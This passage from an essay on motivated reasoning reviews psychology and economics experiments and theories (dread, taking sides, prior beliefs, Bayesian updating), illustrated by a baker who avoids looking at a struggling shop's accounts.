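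A threat can also make people reason better. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave 44 Cornell students a version of the card puzzle. The students first filled in a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis and asked the students to test a rule about it. In half of the pairings of participant and rule, the rule implied that people like the participant had all died early.

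The participants saw four cards, each representing one man, with his lability on one side and his age at death, early or late, on the other. Testing a rule such as "everyone with low lability died early" requires turning over the "low lability" and "late death" cards, because either could reveal a man with low lability who died late. Most people overlook the "late death" card.

Two of the 20 students (10%) who tested a rule about the other type of person chose the right pair of cards, compared with 11 of the 24 (46%) who tested a rule about their own type. Choosing two cards at random would have been right 17% of the time. The students whom the rule did not threaten therefore did worse than chance, probably because the wording of the rule drew them to the wrong card. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points. In a second experiment, the rule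 supported an offensive stereotype about the participants' own group, and people who wanted the rule to be false again did much better.

Offering people money for the right answer has done little to improve their performance on this puzzle. Wanting to be right therefore helped less than wanting a particular rule to be wrong. The students could evidently look for a counterexample, but most did so only when they disliked the rule. The baker may likewise look carefully for errors in the sibling's spreadsheet but not in their own.

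### Coming shocks and a test for Huntington's disease

A common weakness of experiments on health scares is that people may doubt bad news about themselves because they already thought it unlikely, not because they wish it were false. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* by having people judge something they had no earlier beliefs about.

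Sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one direction was dangerous. If the pattern tilted that way, the person had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer didn't affect the chance of a shock, and they could earn more by being accurate. They were still less accurate when the pattern tilted in the dangerous direction. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a general tendency to see left or right tilts cannot explain the result.

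Four online experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money, bringing the total to 1,714 people, and found the same bias. It was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out. Some people consistently showed more bias than others, and those who reported more anxiety tended to show more.

Engelmann and colleagues also wrote down a formula for how much wishful thinking to expect from someone who trades comfort against accuracy:

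W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is the gap in the person's confidence in the right answer between safe and dangerous patterns. Z is how bad the shock would be, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading the shock. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is for the person to deceive themselves, which is higher when the evidence is clear.

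Suppose σqZ is 1, M is 4 and λ is 3. Then W is 2/10, or 0.2. A person whose honest confidence in the right answer is 70% will feel 80% sure if the pattern is safe and 60% sure if it is dangerous. Raising the prize, M, from 4 to 14 halves the gap between those two figures.

The formula correctly predicted the basic effect and the effect of unclear evidence, but in most of the tests it was wrong about prizes and losses. Raising the prize as much as 200-fold did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated more. Larger losses made people more anxious without significantly increasing the bias. So people do not seem to adjust their self-deception closely to what it costs them.

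Prizes did help in the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array contained more red or blue dots, and could count them. The improvement came from people who put in more effort and became more accurate. This suggests that resolving to be honest will help the baker most with things that can be counted, such as till receipts, and least with impressions of how busy the shop has felt.

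The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. When a pattern could bring a prize, the wishful thinking disappeared and people were slightly pessimistic. Earlier research on prizes had produced mixed results, and Michael Thaler found that good news alone is not enough to cause motivated reasoning. At least in these tasks, fear of a loss seems to distort judgement more than hope of a gain. If the same is true of the bakery, the fear of losing the savings will distort the baker's judgement more than the hope of getting rich.

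People can also protect a comfortable belief by not finding out whether it is true. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease with no cure, and a genetic test can tell people at risk whether they will develop it. According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2013 study by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that people at risk were optimistic about their chances before testing but reluctant to take the test, especially when their objective risk was low.

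Declining the test isn't necessarily irrational, because the result can't lead to a cure and someone may reasonably prefer some years of uncertainty to knowing they will get the disease. The optimism is harder to defend, because not knowing is no reason to think the odds are good. Engelmann and colleagues add that the study could not establish whether the optimism came from wishful thinking or from a desire to avoid anxiety. The baker has a weaker excuse for avoiding the accounts, because he or she can still raise prices, cut hours or close before the savings run out.

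### How looking away could become a habit

These experiments show that dread affects conclusions, but they don't show how the brain produces the effect. One explanation uses reinforcement learning, the process by which people and animals repeat actions that turn out better than expected and avoid those that turn out worse.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement must train the parts of the brain that choose actions and mostly leave alone the parts that work out what is there. If someone visits a place full of lions and gets mauled, their brain should learn not to plan such visits. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and a brain that applied the same lesson to eyesight would learn not to recognise lions.

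Some activities are both actions and ways of learning the truth. A person who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn their head to find out whether it is a lion, and a bad experience could discourage them from doing so. Most people would still look for the lion, but they are less reliable about checking whether they owe tax. Alexander suggests that even if reinforcement shapes only about 5% of the thinking involved, that could be enough to teach someone not to check, though it could never convince them that they had paid.

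Applied to the bakery, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The baker opens the February accounts, finds a loss and feels sick for the rest of the evening.
2. The baker's brain comes to associate the accounts with that feeling.
3. In March, the mere thought of opening them brings a flicker of it.
4. The baker starts thinking about the new seating area instead and feels better.
5. The relief rewards the change of subject, so next month it happens sooner.

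Roko Mijic called the result an "ugh field", an area of life that a person has learned to flinch away from. It can spread, so after a while the baker may put off calling the accountant about something unrelated, without knowing why.

In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd describes motivated reasoning as a miniature ugh field around any evidence that might disprove a belief someone values. A thought that might lead to admitting a mistake already feels bad, and so does the prospect of rethinking everything connected with it. People turn away before they consciously face the conclusion, so they don't remember rejecting it. Herd recommends the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose series on "valence" describes how the brain's sense of a thought as good or bad guides what a person thinks about next.

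Herd adds that getting things right is usually rewarding too, so the brain weighs one expected reward against the other. Some people enjoy changing their minds, which partly protects them. Herd doesn't claim to be immune to motivated reasoning, and reports putting off the essay about it for fear of writing it badly.

The account explains why the bias can be hard to notice. It also suggests why a large prize for accuracy might not remove it, since avoiding an unpleasant thought brings relief at once, while the consequences of being wrong come later, perhaps a year later in the baker's case. But Alexander presents the idea as speculation, and neither the tilt experiments nor the medical ones measured whether people learn to avoid thoughts because doing so brings relief. The results would look the same if people played down bad news for some other reason.

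### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

At the extreme, people avoid evidence altogether, but more often they look for as long as it suits them. Motivated stopping means ending an inquiry because the answer so far is welcome. The baker did this by quitting the trade reports once the encouraging ones outnumbered the others, as did the people who stopped early on the disliked student's cards. Motivated continuation means extending an inquiry because the answer so far is unwelcome, as people did when they kept watching the saliva strip in the hope that it would turn green.

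Neither requires anyone to misread a fact. Suppose each month's accounts mistakenly leave out £300 of takings and £300 of costs. The two errors cancel out, so each month's total is correct. January shows a profit of £200, and the baker closes the file. February shows a loss of £200, so the baker goes through it line by line, finds the missing takings, corrects the total to a profit of £100 and stops. The baker now believes that the shop made £300 over the two months, when it actually broke even.

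The correction to February fixed a real error, and the accountant would agree with it. The mistake was to check only one of the two months and to stop at the first slip. This makes the bias hard for the baker to notice, because the baker remembers being thorough about February. It would help to decide how much to check before seeing the total.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much wishes affect reasoning beyond determining when people stop. Arie Kruglanski argued that people reason in much the same sequence whatever they want, and that their goals affect when the process "freezes" into a conclusion. Kunda thought that a wish could also directly affect which facts and rules people draw on, and suggested that it might do so through the questions they ask themselves. People asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour than people asked whether they were introverted,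 even though the question gave them no reason to prefer either answer.

If a wish leads the baker to ask "Is the shop going to make it?", ordinary habits of memory will then lead to a hopeful answer. Kunda thought wishes might do no more than this. But she also described how someone might keep trying different questions until one gave the answer they wanted. After the February loss, the baker might ask whether the weather explained it, then the roadworks, then a mistake by the accountant.

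### When fear makes people believe bad news

An obvious objection to the idea that people believe what comforts them is that they also believe things that distress them. Someone who is afraid of illness may take every headache for a tumour, a jealous husband may become certain of an affair he hopes isn't happening, and the baker may lie awake convinced that the shop is doomed. If people believed what comforted them, anxious people should be the most cheerful, since they have the most to gain from reassurance.

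Kunda's idea about questions could explain how fear leads people to conclusions they hate. A frightened baker who asks "Is the shop failing?" instead of "Is the shop going to make it?" remembers the quiet mornings and the unsold loaves. The fear has steered the baker's reasoning by influencing which question the baker asks. On this account, feelings steer reasoning, but not always towards comfort. The account doesn't explain why the same fear makes one person ask the frightening question and another the reassuring one.

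Another reply is that pessimism also has benefits, since someone who expects the worst has less disappointment to fear. Engelmann and colleagues call this "bracing" and show that it works against wishful thinking in their model. Wishful thinking was stronger than bracing in the experiments with shocks and losses. The slight pessimism about prizes might be a sign of bracing, though the experiments did not establish its cause.

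The reinforcement account can explain gloom in a similar way, because reinforcement learning depends on whether things turn out better or worse than expected. A baker who expects to lose £500 and loses £300 gets a pleasant surprise, which could reward the gloomy forecast. Without some such addition, the account can't easily explain worry, because a painful thought that brought no reward should eventually stop occurring.

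Fear may also be more useful when people can do something about the danger. The people awaiting a shock could not prevent it, so they gained little from an accurate belief beyond the prize. A baker who wrongly fears a bad winter may waste a week looking for cheaper flour, but one who wrongly expects a good winter may lose the lease. When a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger, it makes sense to guard against even a small risk, but it is a mistake to conclude that the danger will probably happen.

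These replies are plausible, but together they make the theory harder to test. If a fearful baker who is too hopeful and one who is too gloomy both count as evidence for it, the theory has to predict in advance which to expect. The tilt experiments did that for shocks and losses, but nobody can yet do it reliably for a question as complicated as whether a bakery will survive. A baker who notices their fear therefore has reason to recheck the forecast, but can't tell from the fear alone whether to raise or lower it.

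## The view that taking sides comes first

On another view of motivated reasoning, taking sides distorts judgement more than hope or fear does. Once people are on a side, conceding any point feels like betraying it, so they defend whatever seems to help. The baker would hope for the shop's survival even if nobody else had an opinion about it, but the sibling predicted failure, and the two have argued about it ever since. A bad month is still evidence about the shop, but it now also counts as a point for the sibling.

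A person's wishes and the side they have taken usually favor the same conclusion, but they can conflict. Suppose the baker is exhausted and would secretly be glad to close. That wish should make the bad accounts look convincing. If the baker explains them away anyway, because closing would prove the sibling right, the quarrel is biasing the baker's reasoning.

### "Arguments are soldiers"

The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), which compares political argument to war and says that "arguments are soldiers". People who know which side they are on feel obliged to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to favour the enemy, because doing otherwise would be like stabbing their own soldiers in the back. Even scientists who weigh evidence fairly in their work can stop doing so when an issue is associated with a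 political party.

The comparison with war implies that people will resist even points that do their conclusion no harm, because in a war every loss helps the enemy. A simple wish for the conclusion to be true does not imply this. In ordinary reasoning, people can accept a point against their conclusion and still hold the conclusion, as when the baker agrees that the rent is too high but still expects the shop to survive. If the sibling remarks that the shop's sign is hard to read from the road, a baker who only wants the shop to survive will be grateful, because a new sign is cheap and might bring in customers, while a baker who is fighting the sibling will defend the sign.

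Yudkowsky's explanation is evolutionary. Politics affected whether our ancestors had allies, wealth and mates, and being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. People who argue about the minimum wage today still have instincts that suited those conditions. The explanation is plausible, but the essay reports no experiments, and the same dangers might equally have favoured people who could judge calmly which side would win.

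### Keeping one's place in a group

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, proposed a related theory, identity-protective cognition, that is easier to test. In this theory, people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they belong to. Their answers to some factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, have become signs of which group they belong to. Someone who changes their mind about such a question risks losing friends or work. Kahan's example is a barber in rural South Carolina who asks customers to sign a petition for action on climate change. The barber would soon be out of a job, and the petition would make almost no difference to the climate.

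This kind of bias can therefore benefit the person who has it. Suppose the wrong climate policy would cost each citizen £10,000, and one person's opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding the policy. On average, holding the wrong opinion costs that person a tenth of a penny. Losing one regular customer over an unpopular opinion would cost far more. People don't need to calculate this, because they learn over the years which opinions their friends welcome. But if millions of people reason this way, they may all end up with the wrong policy and each pay the £10,000.

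Sincere people are more convincing, which may be one reason the barber wouldn't just stay quiet to keep the customers while privately believing whatever the evidence supports. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele describe an experiment on this in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). People took an intelligence test and then bet money on how well they had done, which gave them a reason to be honest about their confidence. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident. People whose confidence the experimenters raised became more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they said it.

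Kahan's argument fits the sibling better than the baker. The sibling loses nothing by being wrong about somebody else's shop, but would be embarrassed to back down. The baker also risks embarrassment, but could lose the savings too. If people's bias depended on its consequences for them, the baker should be the more careful of the two.

### Convictions people did not reason their way to

Kahan's theory starts with people who already belong to a group, while Stanovich asks how people came to hold the beliefs they defend. In *The Bias that Divides Us* (Quillette, 2020), he borrows the psychologist Robert Abelson's distinction between testable beliefs and convictions. People hold testable beliefs because of earlier evidence, whereas they are emotionally committed to their convictions and want them to be true. "Flour will cost more next year" is a testable belief, and "debt is shameful" is a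 conviction.

Stanovich argues that people's convictions come partly from temperament and partly from parents, friends and schools, whose beliefs take hold because they bond a child to relatives and other cherished groups. Because a conviction matters so much to them, people assume that they must have reasoned their way to it. If the baker has always admired people who work for themselves, and the sibling has always feared debt, their quarrel about the bakery may come from those older attitudes.

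In support of this view, Stanovich points out that political values are partly heritable and that personality differences between liberals and conservatives seem to appear early in life. He also reports that people who show strong myside bias on one subject don't tend to show it on others, while some beliefs reliably provoke more bias than others. This would make sense if the bias depended on the belief rather than the person. In May 2020, for example, Americans divided along party lines over whether protests against lockdowns endangered public health. When protests over a different issue began a few weeks later, the two sides swapped positions.

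That reversal is suggestive, although someone could consistently think that one cause justified the risk of infection and another did not. Heritability is also weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that something besides argument influences people's politics, but temperament could do this by changing what people want, in which case the explanation would still be wishes. Stanovich's definition of a conviction already includes wanting it to be true, so his account competes less with the previous view than it first appears to. It mainly adds that people often get these wants from their families and groups.

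### One football match, two accounts of it

The classic evidence that people on different sides see different facts comes from a football match between the American universities Dartmouth and Princeton in November 1951. The referees penalised both teams repeatedly, and Princeton's star player left in the second quarter with a broken nose. The two student newspapers then printed opposite accounts of who was to blame for the rough play.

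*They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954) tested what supporters actually saw. Hastorf and Cantril showed students at Dartmouth and Princeton the same film of the game and asked them to note every infraction. According to Dartmouth's Rauner Library (2024), the Dartmouth students counted about four by each team, while the Princeton students counted about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched the film could not see the infractions and insisted that somebody must have cut parts out.

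The two groups agreed about Princeton's play and differed only over Dartmouth's, so at least one group was wrong about Dartmouth. The figures support that conclusion, which is narrower than Hastorf and Cantril's claim that the match "simply is not the same" for different people. Nobody established the true number of infractions, and the Princeton students may have counted correctly.

The study also can't show that loyalty caused the difference. The students had read different newspapers and heard different stories from their friends, so they had different prior beliefs about the match. A person with no loyalty to either team might have seen ten infractions after reading the Princeton paper.

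Kahan and colleagues partly solved this problem in their 2012 study, *They Saw a Protest*. Everyone watched the same film of a demonstration that the police had broken up. The researchers told some people that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic and others that they were outside a military recruitment centre. Whether people saw the protesters obstruct and threaten passers-by depended on whether the supposed cause matched their own values. Because the researchers decided at random which cause to name, differences in the newspapers people read can't explain the result. But people may reasonably have expected some kinds of protester to behave worse than others, so the study does not fully separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of belief.

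### Giving people a side at random

To separate the two, an experimenter has to give people a side they did not choose. The baker may have chosen to open the shop because of what he or she already knew about bread, and the sibling may have chosen to object because of what he or she knew about debt, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is biased. If a coin toss decided who argued for the bakery and who argued against it, two large groups would on average be equally knowledgeable, cautious and hopeful. If their beliefs about the shop then differed, the assigned side must have caused the difference.

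*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which people negotiated a wage on behalf of either a union or its employer. Each side's idea of a fair wage favoured its own interests, and the pairs who disagreed most about fairness had the longest strikes. But the bias may not have caused the long strikes, since stubborn people, for instance, might be both more biased and slower to settle.

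Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer found a way around this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without agreement cost them both legal fees, and if they never agreed, they had to accept the award made by a real judge who had seen the same material. They did not know that this award was $30,560.

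Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral observer would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a bonus. The experimenters varied only the order of events:

- Some people learned their role first, then read the case and made their two estimates.
- Others read the case and made their estimates first, and learned their role just before negotiating.

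Learning the role first widened the gap between what the two sides considered a fair settlement by about $26,000, and the gap between their predictions of the judge's award by about $25,500. These are large differences in a case worth about $30,000. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

Everyone negotiated in a role, with the same money at stake, so wanting to win can't alone explain the failures to settle. People who knew their side while reading formed a different view of the case from the same testimony. Those who learned their side later had already made an estimate, which was evidently harder to change. Autor adds that once the analysis accounted for the gap between the two sides' estimates, when people learned their side no longer seemed to affect whether they settled.

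Knowing about the problem did not protect people. In further experiments with the same lawsuit, which Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe, the researchers warned some participants about the bias. They expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune, and the warning changed neither their estimates nor how often they settled. (Listing the weaknesses of their own case did help.)

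In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. People who knew their role before reading again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect on settlement over a real one. The bias in people's estimates replicated more clearly, at about half its original size. They also found that people settled less because they gave too much weight to the legal arguments on their own side. The baker should probably put more trust in the finding that having a side changes how people read evidence than in the original figures on how often they fail to agree.

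Some evidence of the same effect comes from outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to their own, since a fair salary depends on the comparison, and each side tended to choose districts that supported its position. The baker and the sibling could disagree in the same way if one compared the shop with a thriving bakery in the next town and the other compared it with the café that closed last year. But Autor notes that the negotiators may have chosen their comparisons for tactical reasons without believing in them, and that nobody assigned them to their sides at random.

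### Debaters who believe their own speeches

University debating competitions assign sides at random to skilled debaters who argue for pleasure. Two teams speak for a motion and two against. The teams learn their side only 15 minutes before the debate and cannot look anything up. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments, covering 19 motions.

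The debaters answered questions just before they spoke and again afterwards. Some questions were about facts that would help one side. In a debate on whether to regret free movement within the European Union, for example, they estimated the chance that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought open borders did their country more harm than good. They also estimated the chance that the side in favour of the motion would win most of the debates on it in other rooms. Asking about other rooms measured how strong they thought the case was, rather than their confidence in their own debating. They could win money for accurate answers to both kinds of question. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

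Before the tournament, debaters who would later speak for and against a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each group more inclined to believe facts that favoured its side. Their confidence in the case for the motion differed by 6 points, but their donations were nearly the same.

An hour of hearing both sides did not clearly narrow either gap. Schwardmann and colleagues checked that the debaters had been listening, and found that the number of opposing arguments the debaters could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. At the two online tournaments, about four-fifths of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

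Debaters with more years of practice had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest, but they were just as overconfident in their side's case. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. But even when the prize was €50, the bias cost debaters an average of only about €2 compared with the adjudicators, who had no side. The baker has much more to lose, and the experiment can't show whether an amount that large would make a difference.

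Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones by expressing each effect in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Sides | What people judged | Effect of the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Loewenstein | Union or employer | Fair wage | 0.78 |
| *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* | Motorcyclist or driver | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
| | | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Hippel and Hoeppner | Motorcyclist or driver | Fair settlement | 0.65 |
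| | | Judge's award | 0.39 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | For or against a motion | Facts | 0.26 |
| | | Strength of the case | 0.23 |
| | | Donation | 0.05 |

The effects on the debaters are far smaller than those in the earlier experiments. Journals may have been readier to publish large effects, and experimenters may have chosen cases that gave people plenty of room to disagree. The debaters' results also varied widely by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. The debaters' figure of a quarter of a standard deviation is probably the better guide to how much taking a side affects a practised arguer in 15 minutes. No experiment has measured the effect of arguing against a relative for a year or more, as the baker has.

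### Loyalty, or just practice at arguing?

These experiments show that having a side is enough to bias people who had no earlier stake in the question. The reason is less clear, because a side usually comes with something to gain. The motorcyclist received more money if the settlement was high, and the debaters wanted to win. Self-interest can produce similar results without an opponent. In a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, people considered what someone who had worked ten hours should earn if someone who had worked seven earned $25. Their average answer was $35.24 if they had worked the ten hours themselves and $30.29 if the other person had. But people also favour their side when the money is someone else's. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students acting for a client.

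Debaters also probably feel little loyalty to a position they were given fifteen minutes earlier and will drop by the next round. Schwardmann and colleagues found a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Debaters worked harder to think of arguments for their own side, then seemed to forget that this was why they had so many. The same thing could happen to the baker after rehearsing the case for the bakery before every family dinner, even without any hostility towards the sibling.

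The donations are weak evidence in the same direction. Debaters' own politics affected their donations about four times as much as the side they had drawn did, but the side they had drawn affected their factual beliefs more than their politics did. Perhaps arguing for a position changes what people think is true more readily than what they care about. This is uncertain because many debaters at the online tournaments seem to have rushed the donation question, and at the earlier tournaments, where staff supervised them more closely, the side they had drawn did affect their donations.

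There was some evidence that believing one's own case helps people persuade others. Debaters whose opinions happened to match the side they drew got higher scores from the judges, much as confident people were more persuasive in the experiment with the intelligence test. Such belief would help the baker get a loan from a bank but make it harder to decide well whether to take one.

### Rationalising without an audience

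John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* against the theory that motivated reasoning evolved because it helped people negotiate with each other. If that were so, people should do less of it when nobody else is involved, and Wentworth argues that everyday life doesn't look like this. He describes playing a computer game at ten in the evening, knowing that it is time for bed, but reasoning that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour can't do much harm, even though nobody is there to persuade. One could say that the player is making excuses to an imaginary audience, but Wentworth doubts that anyone starting from the social theory would have predicted the example.

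Wentworth also gives the example of apologies. Admitting fault is often the best way to keep other people's goodwill, yet people still make up a story about why they did nothing wrong. He accepts that the theory fits some cases. For example, someone who stays talking for two hours when they should be picking up their partner will defend the decision better if they have first convinced themselves that it was reasonable.

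Wentworth's own explanation is that people judge plans in two ways. The older way is by whether they will feel good soon, and the newer way is by their long-term effects, including what others will think. The older process generates thoughts until one passes the newer test, such as the thought about the natural stopping point. On this account, motivated reasoning has no benefit and is a side effect of having acquired long-term planning so recently. One commenter objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any obvious short-term reward, unless the belief is itself the reward. Another, who developed the "valence" account that Herd recommends, thought that account was enough to explain motivated reasoning.

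The late-night game is a strong objection to the claim that taking sides is the root of all such bias. So is the experiment in which Engelmann and colleagues showed tilted patterns to people who were expecting a shock, since those people had no opponent and no group to please. The apology counts against the idea that the bias is useful, but not against this claim, because it is what one would expect if conceding a point feels like betrayal. The baker who called the sibling a coward could probably end the quarrel by apologising, but instead prepares a case for why the word was fair.

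Taking a side is therefore one of several things that can each bias reasoning on their own. The baker may avoid the February accounts out of dread, with no thought of the sibling, and then dispute the sibling's comments on the rent out of rivalry. Resolving either the dread or the rivalry would leave the other in place.

The baker can get a rough idea of how much the quarrel affects their judgment by imagining the same criticism coming from someone else. If a supplier's remark that the bread is too expensive seems worth considering, but the sibling's identical remark seems ignorant, the difference comes from who said it. Some difference in trust is reasonable, since the supplier may know more about bread. But that doesn't justify trusting the supplier more about the sign, which the sibling can read from the road as well as anyone.

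## The view that prior beliefs explain most of it, and the experiments that test this

Some of the baker's distrust of the sibling may have nothing to do with rivalry. If the baker has good grounds to expect the shop to survive, anyone who predicts failure is probably wrong and may well be a poor judge of bakeries. Someone with no hopes or loyalties could reason the same way. Several psychologists and political scientists think this explains much of what looks like motivated reasoning, and that people respond differently to the same evidence mainly because they started with different beliefs.

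### The death penalty study

In the classic experiment in this dispute (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), supporters and opponents of capital punishment all read two invented studies, one with evidence that it deters crime and one with evidence against. Both groups rated the study that supported their view more highly, and both said they had become surer of that view.

The ratings are easier to defend than the growing certainty. When an experiment in 2011 seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light, most physicists suspected a fault in the equipment, and the team later found a loose cable. The physicists had excellent reasons to believe that nothing travels faster than light, so it made sense to doubt the experiment because of its result. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that this kind of suspicion can be reasonable. They objected to people then using the evidence they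 had discounted to strengthen the belief that had made them discount it.

Hahn and Harris (2014) argue in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that researchers must work out what an ideal reasoner would conclude before they can measure bias, because their intuitions about this may be wrong. A small example shows how much such a reasoner can distrust bad news.

### How someone with no motive can distrust bad news

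Suppose a consultant predicts that the bakery will fail. The consultant is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who flips a coin. The baker gives the shop an 80% chance of surviving and the sibling gives it 20%. Suppose also that neither cares what happens to it.

An expert would predict failure only if the shop was going to fail, and the baker puts the chance of that at 20%. A fraud would predict failure half the time. The baker's trust in the consultant should therefore be:

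0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The sibling thinks failure is 80% likely, so their trust should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The two started with the same opinion of the consultant and heard the same sentence, but now one thinks the consultant is probably a fraud and the other thinks the consultant probably isn't.

| | Chance of survival before | Trust in the consultant after | Chance of survival after |
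|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 80% | 29% | 57% |
| Sibling | 20% | 62% | 8% |

The last column is calculated using the Bayes factor. If the shop is going to survive, there is a 25% chance that the consultant predicts failure, because only a fraud whose coin lands the wrong way would do so. If the shop is going to fail, the chance is 75%. The prediction therefore multiplies each listener's odds that the shop will survive by a third. The baker's odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, and the sibling's fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 12.

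So a reasonable baker can doubt the consultant but must still become less hopeful. A baker who lowers the consultant's credibility to 29%, and then works out the effect of the prediction as if 29% had been the starting figure, mistakenly uses the same prior belief twice and ends at 69% instead of 57%. Lord, Ross and Lepper accused their participants of a similar mistake.

Suppose there are two such consultants, and one predicts survival while the other predicts failure. The predictions cancel out, so the baker's estimate stays at 80%. But the baker should now put the chance that the optimist is an expert at 53%, and the chance that the pessimist is one at only 13%. This reproduces the one-sided ratings in the death penalty study without any motive. It doesn't reproduce the growing certainty, because the baker ends up exactly as sure as before.

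In more elaborate models, people with no motives can still grow further apart, but *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* notes that these models sometimes need strong assumptions about how people's prior beliefs differ. There may also be less divergence to explain, since Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. A related claim, that contrary evidence strengthens people's original beliefs, has mostly failed to hold up. Herd describes this "backfire effect" as real but rare, and says it appeared for beliefs about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq but not for fairly similar questions.

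### Why people's conclusions can't reveal their motives

In 2019, James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied the same criticism to research on climate opinion. People who dismiss a report on global warming may be protecting their political views, or they may want the truth and distrust the scientists who wrote it. Most studies of climate opinion would get the same results in either case.

In 2025 the political scientist Andrew Little proved that this criticism holds when researchers have a rough guide to people's motives, such as which party they support, but don't know what they believed beforehand. Whatever effect the researchers observe, somebody with different prior beliefs and no motives could have produced it.

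Suppose the evidence justifies even odds that the shop will survive, but hope leads the baker to put them at 4 to 1. The consultant's prediction then lowers the baker's odds to 4 to 3. A stranger whose long experience of the trade justified starting at 4 to 1 would also arrive at 4 to 3. If both then heard the same further evidence, their forecasts would always match, so nobody could tell from the forecasts which of them had been swayed by hope.

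The proof limits what certain experiments can establish, but it doesn't show that people lack motives or explain where their prior beliefs came from. The baker's 80% may come from ten years of working in other people's kitchens, or from a hope that began when the baker first saw the empty shop. In the second case, the prior belief came from earlier motivated reasoning. Herd also doubts that it is fully rational to rely so heavily on one's own starting point when equally intelligent people disagree because they happened to encounter different evidence and different friends first.

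Kahan, in work for the Cultural Cognition Project, explains the difference in terms of the Bayes factor, the weight a person gives new evidence. People who show confirmation bias base that weight on what they already believe, while people protecting their place in a group base it on what suits the group. To tell the two apart, experimenters need situations in which prior belief and group loyalty would lead to different answers.

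### Messages that should teach people nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) found a way to stop prior beliefs from affecting the result. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it had been 54 per million at the start. They earned the most by giving the median of their beliefs, which is the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

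Each person then read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, but people weren't told which. They had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News, and could earn money for accuracy.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million and reads that the true figure is higher. By the Republican's own account, there is a 50% chance that the figure is above 60, so True News had a 50% chance of sending this message. Fake News would send it if the figure was below 60, which is also 50% likely. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the Republican can infer nothing from the message about who sent it. In the consultant example, the baker could infer something from a prediction of failure because the baker had put the chance of survival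 at 80% rather than 50%. Thaler in effect tailored each question so that this probability was 50% for everyone.

Across nine political topics, people still rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favoured the other party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics individually and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

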